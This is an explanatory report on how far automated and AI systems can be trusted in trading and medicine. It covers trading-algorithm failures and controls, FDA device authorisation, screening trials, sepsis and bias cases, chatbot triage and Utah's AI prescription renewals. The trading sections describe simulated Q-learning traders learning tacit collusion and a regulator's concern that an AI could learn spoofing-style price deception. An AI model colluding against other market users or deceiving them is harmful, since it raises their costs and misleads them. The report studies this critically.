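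The algorithm was designed to spread its sales over the whole day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion when the trader cancelled the order 14 minutes later. By then, further automatic checks had suspended orders worth $163 billion. Even so, an index of European shares fell within five minutes to just over 4% below its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. The FCA fined it £27.8 million, and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority fined it another £33.9 million (PRA, *Final Notice*, 2024).

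A limit on total order size would have stopped the whole mistake. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had one since 2013, but the London desk had none. The warnings did little good because it is hard to find the one that matters in a list of 711.

### Controls on faulty programs

After 2010, US regulators added or strengthened controls at several points between a trading program and the market. Europe has similar controls.

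| Control | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | The broker's system rejects orders that are too large, too far from the market price or duplicated | Many small, valid orders, like those of the fund company in 2010 |
| Kill switch | A firm or exchange cancels all of a program's waiting orders and disconnects it | Damage done before anyone uses it |
| Price band | An exchange refuses to trade a share too far from its recent average price, and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of the band | A decline slow enough for the band to move with it |
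| Market-wide circuit breaker | All US share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, again at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20% | A collapse in a few shares, or a brief fall of less than 7% |

Price bands would have prevented Accenture from trading at one cent, and US regulators also banned stub quotes. Pre-trade limits would have stopped Knight's program early if Knight had connected them. A kill switch would also have helped Knight, but only if someone had been willing to use it before understanding the fault. Knight's staff spent the 45 minutes looking for the cause while the router kept trading.

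The controls can also do harm. On 24 August 2015, a day of heavy selling, US price bands triggered more than 1,200 trading pauses, many of them in exchange-traded funds. Traders who normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings couldn't do so while the fund or its holdings were paused, and some funds traded far below what they were worth. The market-wide breakers worked better in March 2020, when they stopped trading on four days and the market reopened in an orderly way each time. But four days is a small sample, and the selling came from fear of the pandemic, so this record doesn't show how well the breakers would contain a faulty program.

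The public never chose to trust this software. If people are right to rely on it anyway, that is largely because of the rules around it. An exchange can stop trading for five seconds and cancel an absurd trade afterwards, and the firm that makes a mistake usually bears most of the loss, which gives it a strong reason to prevent another. These safeguards support the second premise of the argument from precedent better than the programs' own record does. They also make it a precedent for containing algorithms, so anyone who wants to extend it to a new field needs to show that people there can pause and reverse the algorithms' decisions in the same way.

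### Trading programs that learn

The programs that failed at Knight, at Citigroup and in the fund company's sale followed rules that people had written, but many newer ones learn from data. *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a report by the Dutch markets regulator AFM, describes machine learning as widespread in algorithmic trading and lists benefits. Market makers who predict prices better can offer narrower spreads and stay in the market on volatile days, and execution algorithms that adapt to conditions may get better prices than a fixed schedule would.

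Researchers often study such programs with Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The program keeps an estimate of how much profit each action brings in each situation. After every trade it updates the estimate:

new estimate = (1 − a) × old estimate + a × (profit now + g × best estimated profit later)

Here *a*, between 0 and 1, is the rate at which new experience replaces old in the program's estimates, and *g* is the weight given to later profits. The program usually picks the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another at random.

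*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated a market in which several Q-learning programs traded an asset. Each program knew the asset's true value and chose how heavily to trade on that knowledge. When traders buy an underpriced asset heavily, its price rises towards its true value and the profit disappears. They would all earn more if they all bought a little, but each could gain for a while by buying more than the others. In many versions of the market, the programs learned to trade less aggressively and earned more than they would have under competition, although they couldn't communicate and nobody had instructed them to cooperate.

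This happened in two ways. When there was little random trading and other investors did little to correct the price, the programs learned to punish heavy trading. If the price moved far from the level that cautious trading would produce, which suggested that one of them was trading too heavily, they all traded aggressively and everyone's profits fell. This threat kept them cautious. Economists had worked out the same strategy decades earlier for human cartels. It works only when there is too little random trading to hide heavy trading by one program.

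When there was a lot of random trading, or when other investors kept the price close to its true value, the programs traded cautiously because of a flaw in how they learned. Suppose an aggressive strategy earns $10 on average but varies widely, while a cautious one reliably earns $8. With *a* at 0.5 and later profits ignored, one unlucky loss of $20 cuts the estimate for the aggressive strategy from $10 to −$5 (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × −20). The program switches to the cautious strategy and rarely tries the other again, so the low estimate is rarely corrected. A lucky gain distorts the estimate for less time, because the program keeps using the strategy and later results correct the error. If all the programs become cautious in this way, they all profit at the expense of those who trade at random. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

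In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), Bloomberg columnist Aaron Brown objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement and suggests wrongdoing, whereas the researchers themselves say there was no agreement, communication or intent. His objection is strongest against the second mechanism, in which the programs are simply bad at learning and don't respond to one another's cheating. It is weaker against the first, because a punishment strategy has the same effect as an agreement. Other investors lose the same amount whatever the behaviour is called. But if Brown is right and the law requires an agreement, as cartel law generally does, regulators might have nobody to prosecute.

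A better reason for doubt is that the result comes from a simulation in which all the traders used the same simple algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept. They argue that real firms would also keep to basic algorithms, because a firm that upgraded would provoke its rivals to do the same until nobody made much money. But trading firms have spent heavily to be a few millionths of a second faster, even though their rivals always follow. A firm that noticed its rivals trading too timidly would have a similar incentive to exploit them. Collusion of this kind is possible, but there is not yet good evidence that it raises costs in real markets.

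### Simulated investors in a run on a fund

Programs that learn could also make a panic worse. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), published by the European Central Bank, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues had AI agents act as investors in a mutual fund. Each agent could withdraw its money for a small, certain return or leave it in and get nothing if the fund failed. The fund failed whatever the agents did when the economy was very weak, and could survive even if they all withdrew when the economy was strong enough. In between, its survival depended on how many agents stayed.

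The Q-learning agents all withdrew, even when the economy was strong and the fund was safe. They had lost money in failures during training, and each loss made staying look worse until they stopped trying it. A similar flaw made Dou and colleagues' traders too cautious, but here the caution harmed the agents themselves.

Agents built on large language models never withdrew when the economy was strong. In the middle range they split, although they were identical and had the same instructions, because some expected the others to stay and some expected them to leave. Economic theory has no single answer for what an investor should do in that range, so their disagreement was reasonable, but it made their behaviour hard to predict. When each agent received slightly different private information about the economy, their expectations converged and they acted alike. The Q-learning agents ignored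 the same information.

A simulated fund with one decision is much simpler than a real market, and newer language models may behave differently. The result is most useful as a warning about testing. Two kinds of software with the same goal and facts behaved in opposite ways in a healthy economy, so a regulator can't use tests of one kind to infer how the other will act in a crisis.

### How much autonomy trading firms allow

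The AFM reports that fully autonomous trading by AI agents is not yet widespread and that people usually still approve what such systems do. One of its concerns is that a program given more freedom could discover that placing buy orders before selling raises the price, and so learn the kind of deception that Sarao practised on purpose. The program would have no intent for a prosecutor to prove. The AFM says the firm stays responsible however the program learned to do this, and suggests that every agent able to place orders should have a named person or company behind it.

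The other concern is herding, where algorithms react together to the same information. In April 2025 an account on X with about 1,100 followers falsely claimed that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs. Within minutes the S&P 500 went from 4.7% down to 3.4% up, before the White House denied the story. The AFM presents this as an example of herding. Algorithms probably explain part of the swing, but the AFM doesn't separate their trades from those of people who believed the rumour.

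Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, likewise said in *Agents of change* (June 2026) that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though this could change quickly. If many agents respond to the same trigger in the same way, they could worsen a market fall. The Bank is therefore running simulations with other institutions to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Breeden also raised the possibility of new controls, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a collapse.

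Firms have been cautious about using AI agents that devise and carry out their own strategies, so they have very little experience with them. They have decades of experience with automated orders, but the good everyday results of that older software are weak evidence about AI agents. Existing controls would also miss some of the ways these agents could fail. A circuit breaker is a sensible defence against herding because it responds to sudden price movements, but programs that had learned to collude would cause none. They would make each trade slightly more expensive for everyone else, and regulators would have to look for that in months of trading records.

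## Medical AI devices: what authorisation proves and what trials have shown

Medicine depends more than finance on testing software before doctors use it, because a hospital can't undo a missed tumour the way an exchange can cancel an absurd trade. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell. For most AI devices, its authorisation proves something narrower than an improvement in care, though a patient could easily take it as proof of one.

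### What a device does

A typical device takes a scan and produces a score, a mark on the image or a warning. Triage software, for example, might check each brain scan as it arrives and move any that seem to show bleeding to the top of the radiologist's list. Carey's *U.S. FDA may need to clarify SaMD validation standards* lists other kinds that take measurements from scans, suggest diagnoses or remove noise from images. Most of these devices only assist a doctor.

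Researchers usually judge such a device by two rates:

sensitivity = people with the disease whom it flags / all people with the disease

specificity = people without the disease whom it clears / all people without the disease

A device that flags everybody has perfect sensitivity and a specificity of zero, so neither rate means much without the other.

### How devices reach the market

The FDA has three main routes for devices. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted how many entries on the agency's list of AI devices had taken each one by June 2026:

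| Route | What the company must show | AI authorisations |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | The device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market | 1,553 |
| De Novo | A new kind of device, of low to moderate risk, is safe and effective | 40 |
| Premarket approval | A high-risk device is safe and effective | 21 |

The 510(k) route therefore accounts for 96% of the total. The company doesn't have to run a trial on patients, but it must name an older device, called the predicate, and show that the new one has the same purpose and is about as safe and effective. The new device can then serve as a predicate for the next, so a long chain of products can depend on whatever evidence supported the first. Alshahrani found that 22 of the 40 De Novo devices had created categories in which 181 later devices gained 510(k) clearance. Earlier research he cites traced many AI devices back to predicates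 that contained no AI.

By law, a company must provide "substantial evidence" that a new drug works before selling it. This usually means large randomised trials, though the FDA approves some drugs on indirect measures such as tumour shrinkage. Some difference between the standards for drugs and AI devices is justified, because a drug has to be tested on people, while researchers can run a scan-reading program on thousands of stored scans without putting patients at risk. But a test on stored scans can't show how doctors will respond to the program's output, or whether their patients will live longer as a result.

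### Three devices out of 1,357

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) investigated how often anyone had tested for such benefits. They listed every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025, then searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for papers that mentioned a device or its maker together with words such as "mortality" or "readmission". They also collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's published summaries of 510(k) decisions and looked for papers that cited those numbers.

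Researchers linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial. Twelve had posted results, and 12 had results in a peer-reviewed journal. Three had a trial whose main measure was a patient outcome, such as survival, serious illness or quality of life. Most of the other trials measured accuracy. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34, and 25 had 500 or fewer participants.

The figure of three in 1,357 makes the evidence look slightly worse than it is. About a quarter of the entries on the FDA's list are scanners and other imaging machines that contain some AI, and it would be unreasonable to require a survival trial for software that makes an ultrasound picture clearer. But even if only one device in five needed such a trial, three would still be about 1% of those. Abulibdeh and colleagues also had no comparison group of devices without AI, so we can't tell from their count whether AI devices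 are tested less than others.

A stronger objection is that they could find only what companies and the FDA had made public. Abdul Rahman Diab and William Lotter, researchers at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute who have developed FDA-cleared devices, argue that critics often confuse the rigour of a test with its transparency. *Rigor and transparency in FDA authorization of AI-enabled medical devices* argues that outsiders may sometimes conclude that testing was weak only because they could not see it. Carey reports that, in Diab and Lotter's experience, the FDA expects data from several clinics not involved in training the model, with patients who resemble those it will be used on. They suspect that nearly all AI devices that take measurements from scans were tested on real clinical data, even where the public summary mentions none.

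Diab and Lotter know the FDA's unwritten expectations from the inside, but outsiders can't check their account, and developers have an interest in defending the process. Their argument is convincing about accuracy but does much less to explain the lack of evidence on outcomes, since they also say that radiology devices that assist doctors rely largely on retrospective tests, which use old scans. A company that had shown its device saved lives would have a strong incentive to publish the result. The FDA's files therefore probably contain many accuracy studies that the public can't read, but few unpublished trials of survival.

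Abulibdeh and colleagues accept part of the objection. One of them told AuntMinnie, in *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, that they had expected thin evidence but "did not expect three". The team added that missing public evidence does not prove that the FDA is neglecting its job. They object that doctors can't read the evidence the agency reads. Hospitals therefore have to trust the FDA's judgement. That trust can be warranted, but only for what the FDA assessed, and for most devices it did not assess whether patients fare better.

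### Recalls

If the 510(k) route let many faulty devices through, some of the faults should appear later as recalls. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. (A recall doesn't always take a device out of use, because the company may be able to correct it.)

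About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all 510(k) devices, but only 3.4% of the devices had been recalled by then. The high share of early recalls partly reflects how new many of the devices are, because a device cleared last year can't yet have a recall in its fifth year. Recalls are still most common in the first year in Lee and colleagues' other calculations, which allow for this, though the pattern is less dramatic than the 43% figure suggests. The rate falls from 3.4% of devices in the first year to about 1.6% a year over the next two and 0.9% a year over the two after that.

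A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department was "not able to confirm" the numbers. A second team later obtained broadly similar numbers. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that companies had recalled 43 of 903 devices.

The two teams differ more on whether testing prevents recalls. In Lee and colleagues' analysis, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation. In Ren and colleagues' raw figures, 7.8% of devices without a clinical study were recalled, compared with 2.6% of those with one. But Ren and colleagues also accounted for whether a device was pure software or included hardware, which can fail in more ways. For a typical device, they estimated a first-year recall risk of 4.9% without a clinical study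 and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely. Testing may well prevent recalls, but the type of device probably explains part of the apparent effect.

A low rate of product recalls is weak evidence that devices are accurate, because somebody must notice a fault before a company can recall a device. A radiologist who expects a program to miss one tumour in ten will not easily notice that it is missing two in ten.

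### A randomised trial of AI in breast screening

The strongest evidence for any medical AI comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, which is hard to sustain where radiologists are scarce. Researchers at Lund University tested whether AI could make much of the second reading unnecessary. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists.

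*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes a procedure in which a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. In earlier studies on old mammograms, the top tenth had contained 87% to 90% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening. For scores of 8 and above, the program could also mark suspicious areas, which the radiologists saw after reading the image without them. For the riskiest 1% of mammograms, the radiologists had instructions to call the woman back unless the program's alarm was obviously false.

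The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round. Some are tumours the radiologists missed, and others have grown since. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found by screening, so a screening programme should have as few as possible. The table combines results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

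| | AI-supported | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The radiologists did 44% fewer readings, and the results were about as good or better. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The researchers set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, weighing that risk against the work saved. The AI group's rate was 0.88 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The top of that range is below 1.20, so the AI-supported method passed.

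The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Lund University announced a 12% fall, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Whether saving so much of the radiologists' time justifies a possible rise of that size depends on values, and a woman invited for screening might judge it differently from a hospital manager.

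The improvement in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Gommers and colleagues calculated sensitivity as the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of screening and interval cancers. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the interval. The AI group therefore had 420 cancers in all and the other group 355, although random assignment should have made the true numbers about equal. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap. Some of the extra cancers would probably have surfaced years later, and finding those early is the purpose of screening. Others may have been overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have harmed the woman. Both kinds raise the measured sensitivity. Hernström and colleagues offer some reassurance, since the extra invasive cancers were mostly small ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and about half of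 the extra cancers confined to the milk ducts were of the most serious grade. Later screening rounds could settle the question, because if the extra cancers really were found early, the AI group should have fewer cancers afterwards.

Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), praises the trial's size and design but points out that it took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. The trial also didn't measure long-term outcomes such as deaths. Its result applies to the whole procedure, including the instructions to the radiologists, not to the software alone. In the US, one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, so the procedure couldn't reduce work there by removing a second reading.

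MASAI nevertheless provides much better grounds for trust than most devices have. The software also had a small amount of autonomy in the trial, since its scores determined, without anyone's approval, which women's images had a second reader. A radiologist still looked at every image, so a wrongly low score removed only the second reading.

### Why the count of three probably leaves this trial out

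MASAI is almost certainly missing from the 34 trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues counted, although their paper cites its early results. The program it tested has FDA clearance, according to *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, and the trial is on the US register they used. But MASAI ran at four sites in Sweden, and none of the 34 trials took place solely in one country outside the US. The one trial with an unknown location is unlikely to be MASAI, because MASAI's sites are named.

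Abulibdeh and colleagues missed MASAI because of how they searched. They took trial numbers from the documents behind each FDA clearance, where a university's trial of a product for its own health service has no reason to appear. Their other search looked for words such as "mortality" and "readmission", which a screening trial does not measure. Even if they had found MASAI, they might not have counted it with the three, because they classed accuracy as an indirect measure and MASAI's investigators describe it as a screening-accuracy trial. MASAI measured interval cancers, which matter far more to patients than a program's score on old scans does but are still not deaths or disabilities.

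The count is best read as a minimum, because it understates the evidence for at least one product and may do the same for others that foreign health services have tested. These omissions are unlikely to change the general conclusion, because trials as large as MASAI are rare and hard to overlook.

### Two algorithms that spread before outsiders tested them

Two older algorithms show what can happen when US hospitals adopt software before testing it. Both came into use without FDA clearance, so they are evidence about how hospitals choose software, not about the 510(k) route.

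Epic, a company that sells electronic medical records, released a model in 2018 to predict sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill within days. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In an independent test published by Andrew Wong and colleagues in 2021, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients, according to Abulibdeh and colleagues. Other independent tests produced very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. Chance would give 0.5, so the model ranged from useless to fairly good depending on where it was tested.

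Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest that one reason for the failure is that the model used antibiotic orders to make its predictions. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the predictions partly reflected that suspicion. Hospitals commonly install sepsis tools without checking them on their own patients, which is how a weak model could spread so widely.

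Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. It did better than the first version everywhere, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. But a good AUC can still mean a great many false alarms when a disease is uncommon. At the University of Michigan, 4.1% of the patients in the analysis developed sepsis. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of them, the specificity was 83%, and 1,000 patients would divide roughly like this:

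| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 25 | 163 |
| No alert | 16 | 796 |

Of the 188 alerts, 25 (13%) would be correct. At the other three health systems, the share was 20% to 26%. The alert threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also varied, from a score of 14 in Michigan to 37 in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more patients or overwhelm its nurses with alerts.

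By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations still had the first, four years after the critical test. The new study is a much better test of accuracy, but it didn't measure whether the alerts helped more patients survive. An alert doesn't improve survival if it arrives after the doctor has started treatment or if a tired nurse dismisses it.

The other algorithm had a subtler flaw. US health systems used it to choose which patients with complex illnesses would get extra help, such as more attention from nurses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm* (2019) that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The algorithm used the predicted cost of each patient's care as a measure of illness. But Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less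 on them than on equally ill white patients.

Suppose two women have equally severe diabetes and heart disease. One sees specialists regularly, and her care costs $12,000 a year. The other struggles to get appointments, and her care costs $7,000. An algorithm that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the first woman as needier, although the second may have more to gain from a nurse's help. A test of its cost predictions would show nothing wrong, much as a test of Schwab's robo-adviser would have shown that the software followed its instructions. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing the scores with signs of illness in patients' records.

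The researchers estimated that correcting the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. By then the algorithm was affecting millions of people. The researchers later worked with its manufacturer, and a version that predicted health as well as cost was much less biased. The bias was fairly simple to correct once found, but nobody had been required to check for it before health systems began using the algorithm.

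### A device that diagnoses without a doctor

A few authorised devices do make a diagnosis on their own. The first in any field of medicine was IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018 through the De Novo route. It checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness if untreated. Fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should, so the company designed the device for ordinary doctors' surgeries. Staff photograph the patient's eyes, and the software determines whether the patient needs to see an eye specialist, without a doctor reviewing the images first.

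*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the test that led to the device's authorisation. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the device. The researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, where existing staff operated the system after about four hours' training. To establish the correct diagnoses, a specialist centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes, taken by expert photographers. The device had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, above the targets of 85% and 82.5% that the researchers had discussed with the FDA beforehand. The confidence interval for sensitivity starts at 81.8%, so the true figure could be a little below its target.

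An almost identical version had achieved a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory set of images. The device therefore missed about 13% of cases when the laboratory figure would have led people to expect 3%. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the difference to less skilled photographers, a less selective group of patients and a stricter standard for the right answer. Most assistive devices have been tested only on stored images.

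The missed cases were mostly less urgent ones. The device flagged every patient with the more serious grades of retinopathy, including all 16 with the most advanced form. It also compares well with the likely alternatives. In earlier studies that used the same grading scale, ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly caught between 33% and 73% of cases. Many patients would otherwise have had no examination.

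The device's design limits the harm it can do. The software checks for only one condition, and its makers fixed the program before the trial began, so the FDA authorised the same version that the researchers had tested. If the photographs are too poor, the software reports this and gives no diagnosis, as happened with 4% of patients. A specialist examines everyone it refers and can correct a false alarm. A false all-clear is more dangerous because the patient's eyes may not be checked again until the next yearly screening. A patient could also take an all-clear to mean that she has no other eye disease. In the trial, the device did not flag six people with a possible sign of glaucoma, which it was not built to detect.

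*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* cites the manufacturer's report that more than 1,000 clinics use the system. Competitors have had to produce similar evidence. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of a later device, with more than 1,200 patients in total. Diab and Lotter want the FDA to require studies on new patients for any software that interprets radiology scans by itself, but to keep accepting studies on stored scans for software that assists a doctor. This division is sensible because a doctor who reads the scan may catch the program's mistakes, though some doctors defer to it too readily.

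Even the eye-screening trials measured accuracy, not whether patients kept their sight. This gap matters less than it does for sepsis alerts, because there is already good evidence that finding retinopathy early and treating it prevents blindness. A correct referral is therefore likely to help if the patient goes to the appointment.

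## Health chatbots and AI that renews prescriptions

Users can type anything into a general chatbot, whereas the eye-screening device takes one kind of input, checks for one disease and runs one fixed program. Nobody can list in advance the cases a chatbot will have to handle, and it has no single intended use for a regulator to judge. The company can also replace the underlying model several times a year, and tests of the old model may be a poor guide to the new one. Most companies offer their chatbots as sources of information, not as medical devices, and don't seek FDA clearance, so people who ask one about chest pain are usually relying on software that no regulator has reviewed for that purpose.

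### Accurate models, inaccurate conversations

Language models do well on medical exam questions, but patients rarely describe their symptoms as completely as an exam does. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. They gave 1,298 people in the UK doctor-written descriptions of medical problems. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, as a control, whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

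| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either task. Given the full description, the models could nearly always name a relevant condition, so most of that loss happened in the conversation. Users often left out important symptoms. In most conversations the model still mentioned a relevant condition, but often alongside wrong ones, and many users didn't pick it out. The models also gave inconsistent advice. When two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

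The participants were not ill. A real patient can describe her own pain better than a stranger's, but she may be too frightened or confused to describe it well. Even a good description would not ensure the right choice of care, because the models got it wrong almost half the time when they had all the facts. Bean and colleagues also had language models play the patients, but these simulated conversations did not predict how badly real people would do.

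Companies have since replaced all three models with much stronger ones. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 written cases, varying the circumstances of each, and collected 960 responses. The chatbot recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes, but in 52% of emergencies it recommended less urgent care than doctors thought necessary. In some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, it advised the patient to see a doctor within a day or two. In borderline cases, its advice tended to be less urgent if a friend or relative played down the symptoms.

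The researchers designed the cases to be difficult, so the 52% error rate doesn't apply to everyday questions. They also submitted the cases themselves, so the test can't show whether newer chatbots are better at getting the facts from real users. It does suggest that at least one newer product was still weak at choosing the right level of care.

The results are better when a clinician uses the software. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. A tool built on an OpenAI model checked clinicians' notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, but their patients were not clearly more likely to report feeling better. OpenAI took part in the study. The clinicians examined the patients, supplied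 the facts and decided whether each warning made sense, which avoided most of the difficulties that Bean and colleagues found.

### How Utah lets AI renew prescriptions

When the refills a doctor has authorised run out, a licensed prescriber normally has to renew the prescription. In Utah, software from the telehealth company Doctronic now takes part in that decision. The Utah Department of Commerce calls this the first state-approved programme of its kind in the country (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026).

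Utah created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and gave it the power to temporarily waive state rules so that companies can test AI. In October 2025 the office and the state's licensing division agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against Doctronic for 12 months. The service opened in December, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review, and the state announced it on 6 January 2026. Each renewal cost $4.

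The programme is for Utah residents who already have a prescription for one of 192 drugs. The list includes common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, as well as contraceptives and blood thinners. It leaves out controlled substances and injections. The signed contract, which the state published as Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), sets out these steps:

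1. The patient opens an account, and an outside service verifies her identity.
2. She photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the name and reads the drug and dose.
3. The software looks her up in Surescripts, a national database of prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a doctor.
4. The AI interviews her. It asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any laboratory tests she should have had.
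5. The AI either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor.

The AI can't change a dose or start a new drug. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor, and patients can ask for a doctor at any point. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

Doctors were to check less of the AI's work as the pilot went on:

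| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Utah later made the first phase stricter. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can move to phase 2, and the office has to approve the move. Under the original rule, 250 renewals mostly for blood-pressure pills could have moved blood thinners to phase 2 as well.

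Before the launch, the main evidence for the system was a company study of 500 urgent-care cases, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the doctor's 99.2% of the time. Urgent care is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for years, and both of Doctronic's chief executives co-wrote the study. One of them, Adam Oskowitz, nevertheless called the AI "infinitely safer than a human doctor", according to Becker's Hospital Review.

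### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from phase 1. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Some reports put doctors' agreement with the recommended renewals at 91% and others at 97%. Both figures come from the state's data sheet, but they measure different things.

The first figure comes from TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, which reports that the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before approving the other 9%. The second figure is explained in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. A second doctor reviewed the case when the first wanted more information, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two thought the renewal appropriate. Out of 100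 requests, the results would be roughly as follows.

| AI's decision | Doctors' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 66 |
| Renew | First doctor wanted more information, second approved | 4 |
| Renew | Neither doctor approved | 2 |
| Pass to a doctor | Doctor agreed | 19 |
| Pass to a doctor | Doctor thought this overcautious | 9 |

The 91% is the better guide to how the AI compares with a single doctor. Second doctors reviewed only the cases where the first had disagreed with the AI, so their opinions could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If they had also reviewed the cases where the first doctor agreed with the AI, they would probably have questioned some of those. But the second doctor sided with the AI in about two-thirds of the disputed cases, so doctors disagreed with each other about many of the first doctors' objections. The State of Utah's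 *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, also reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other.

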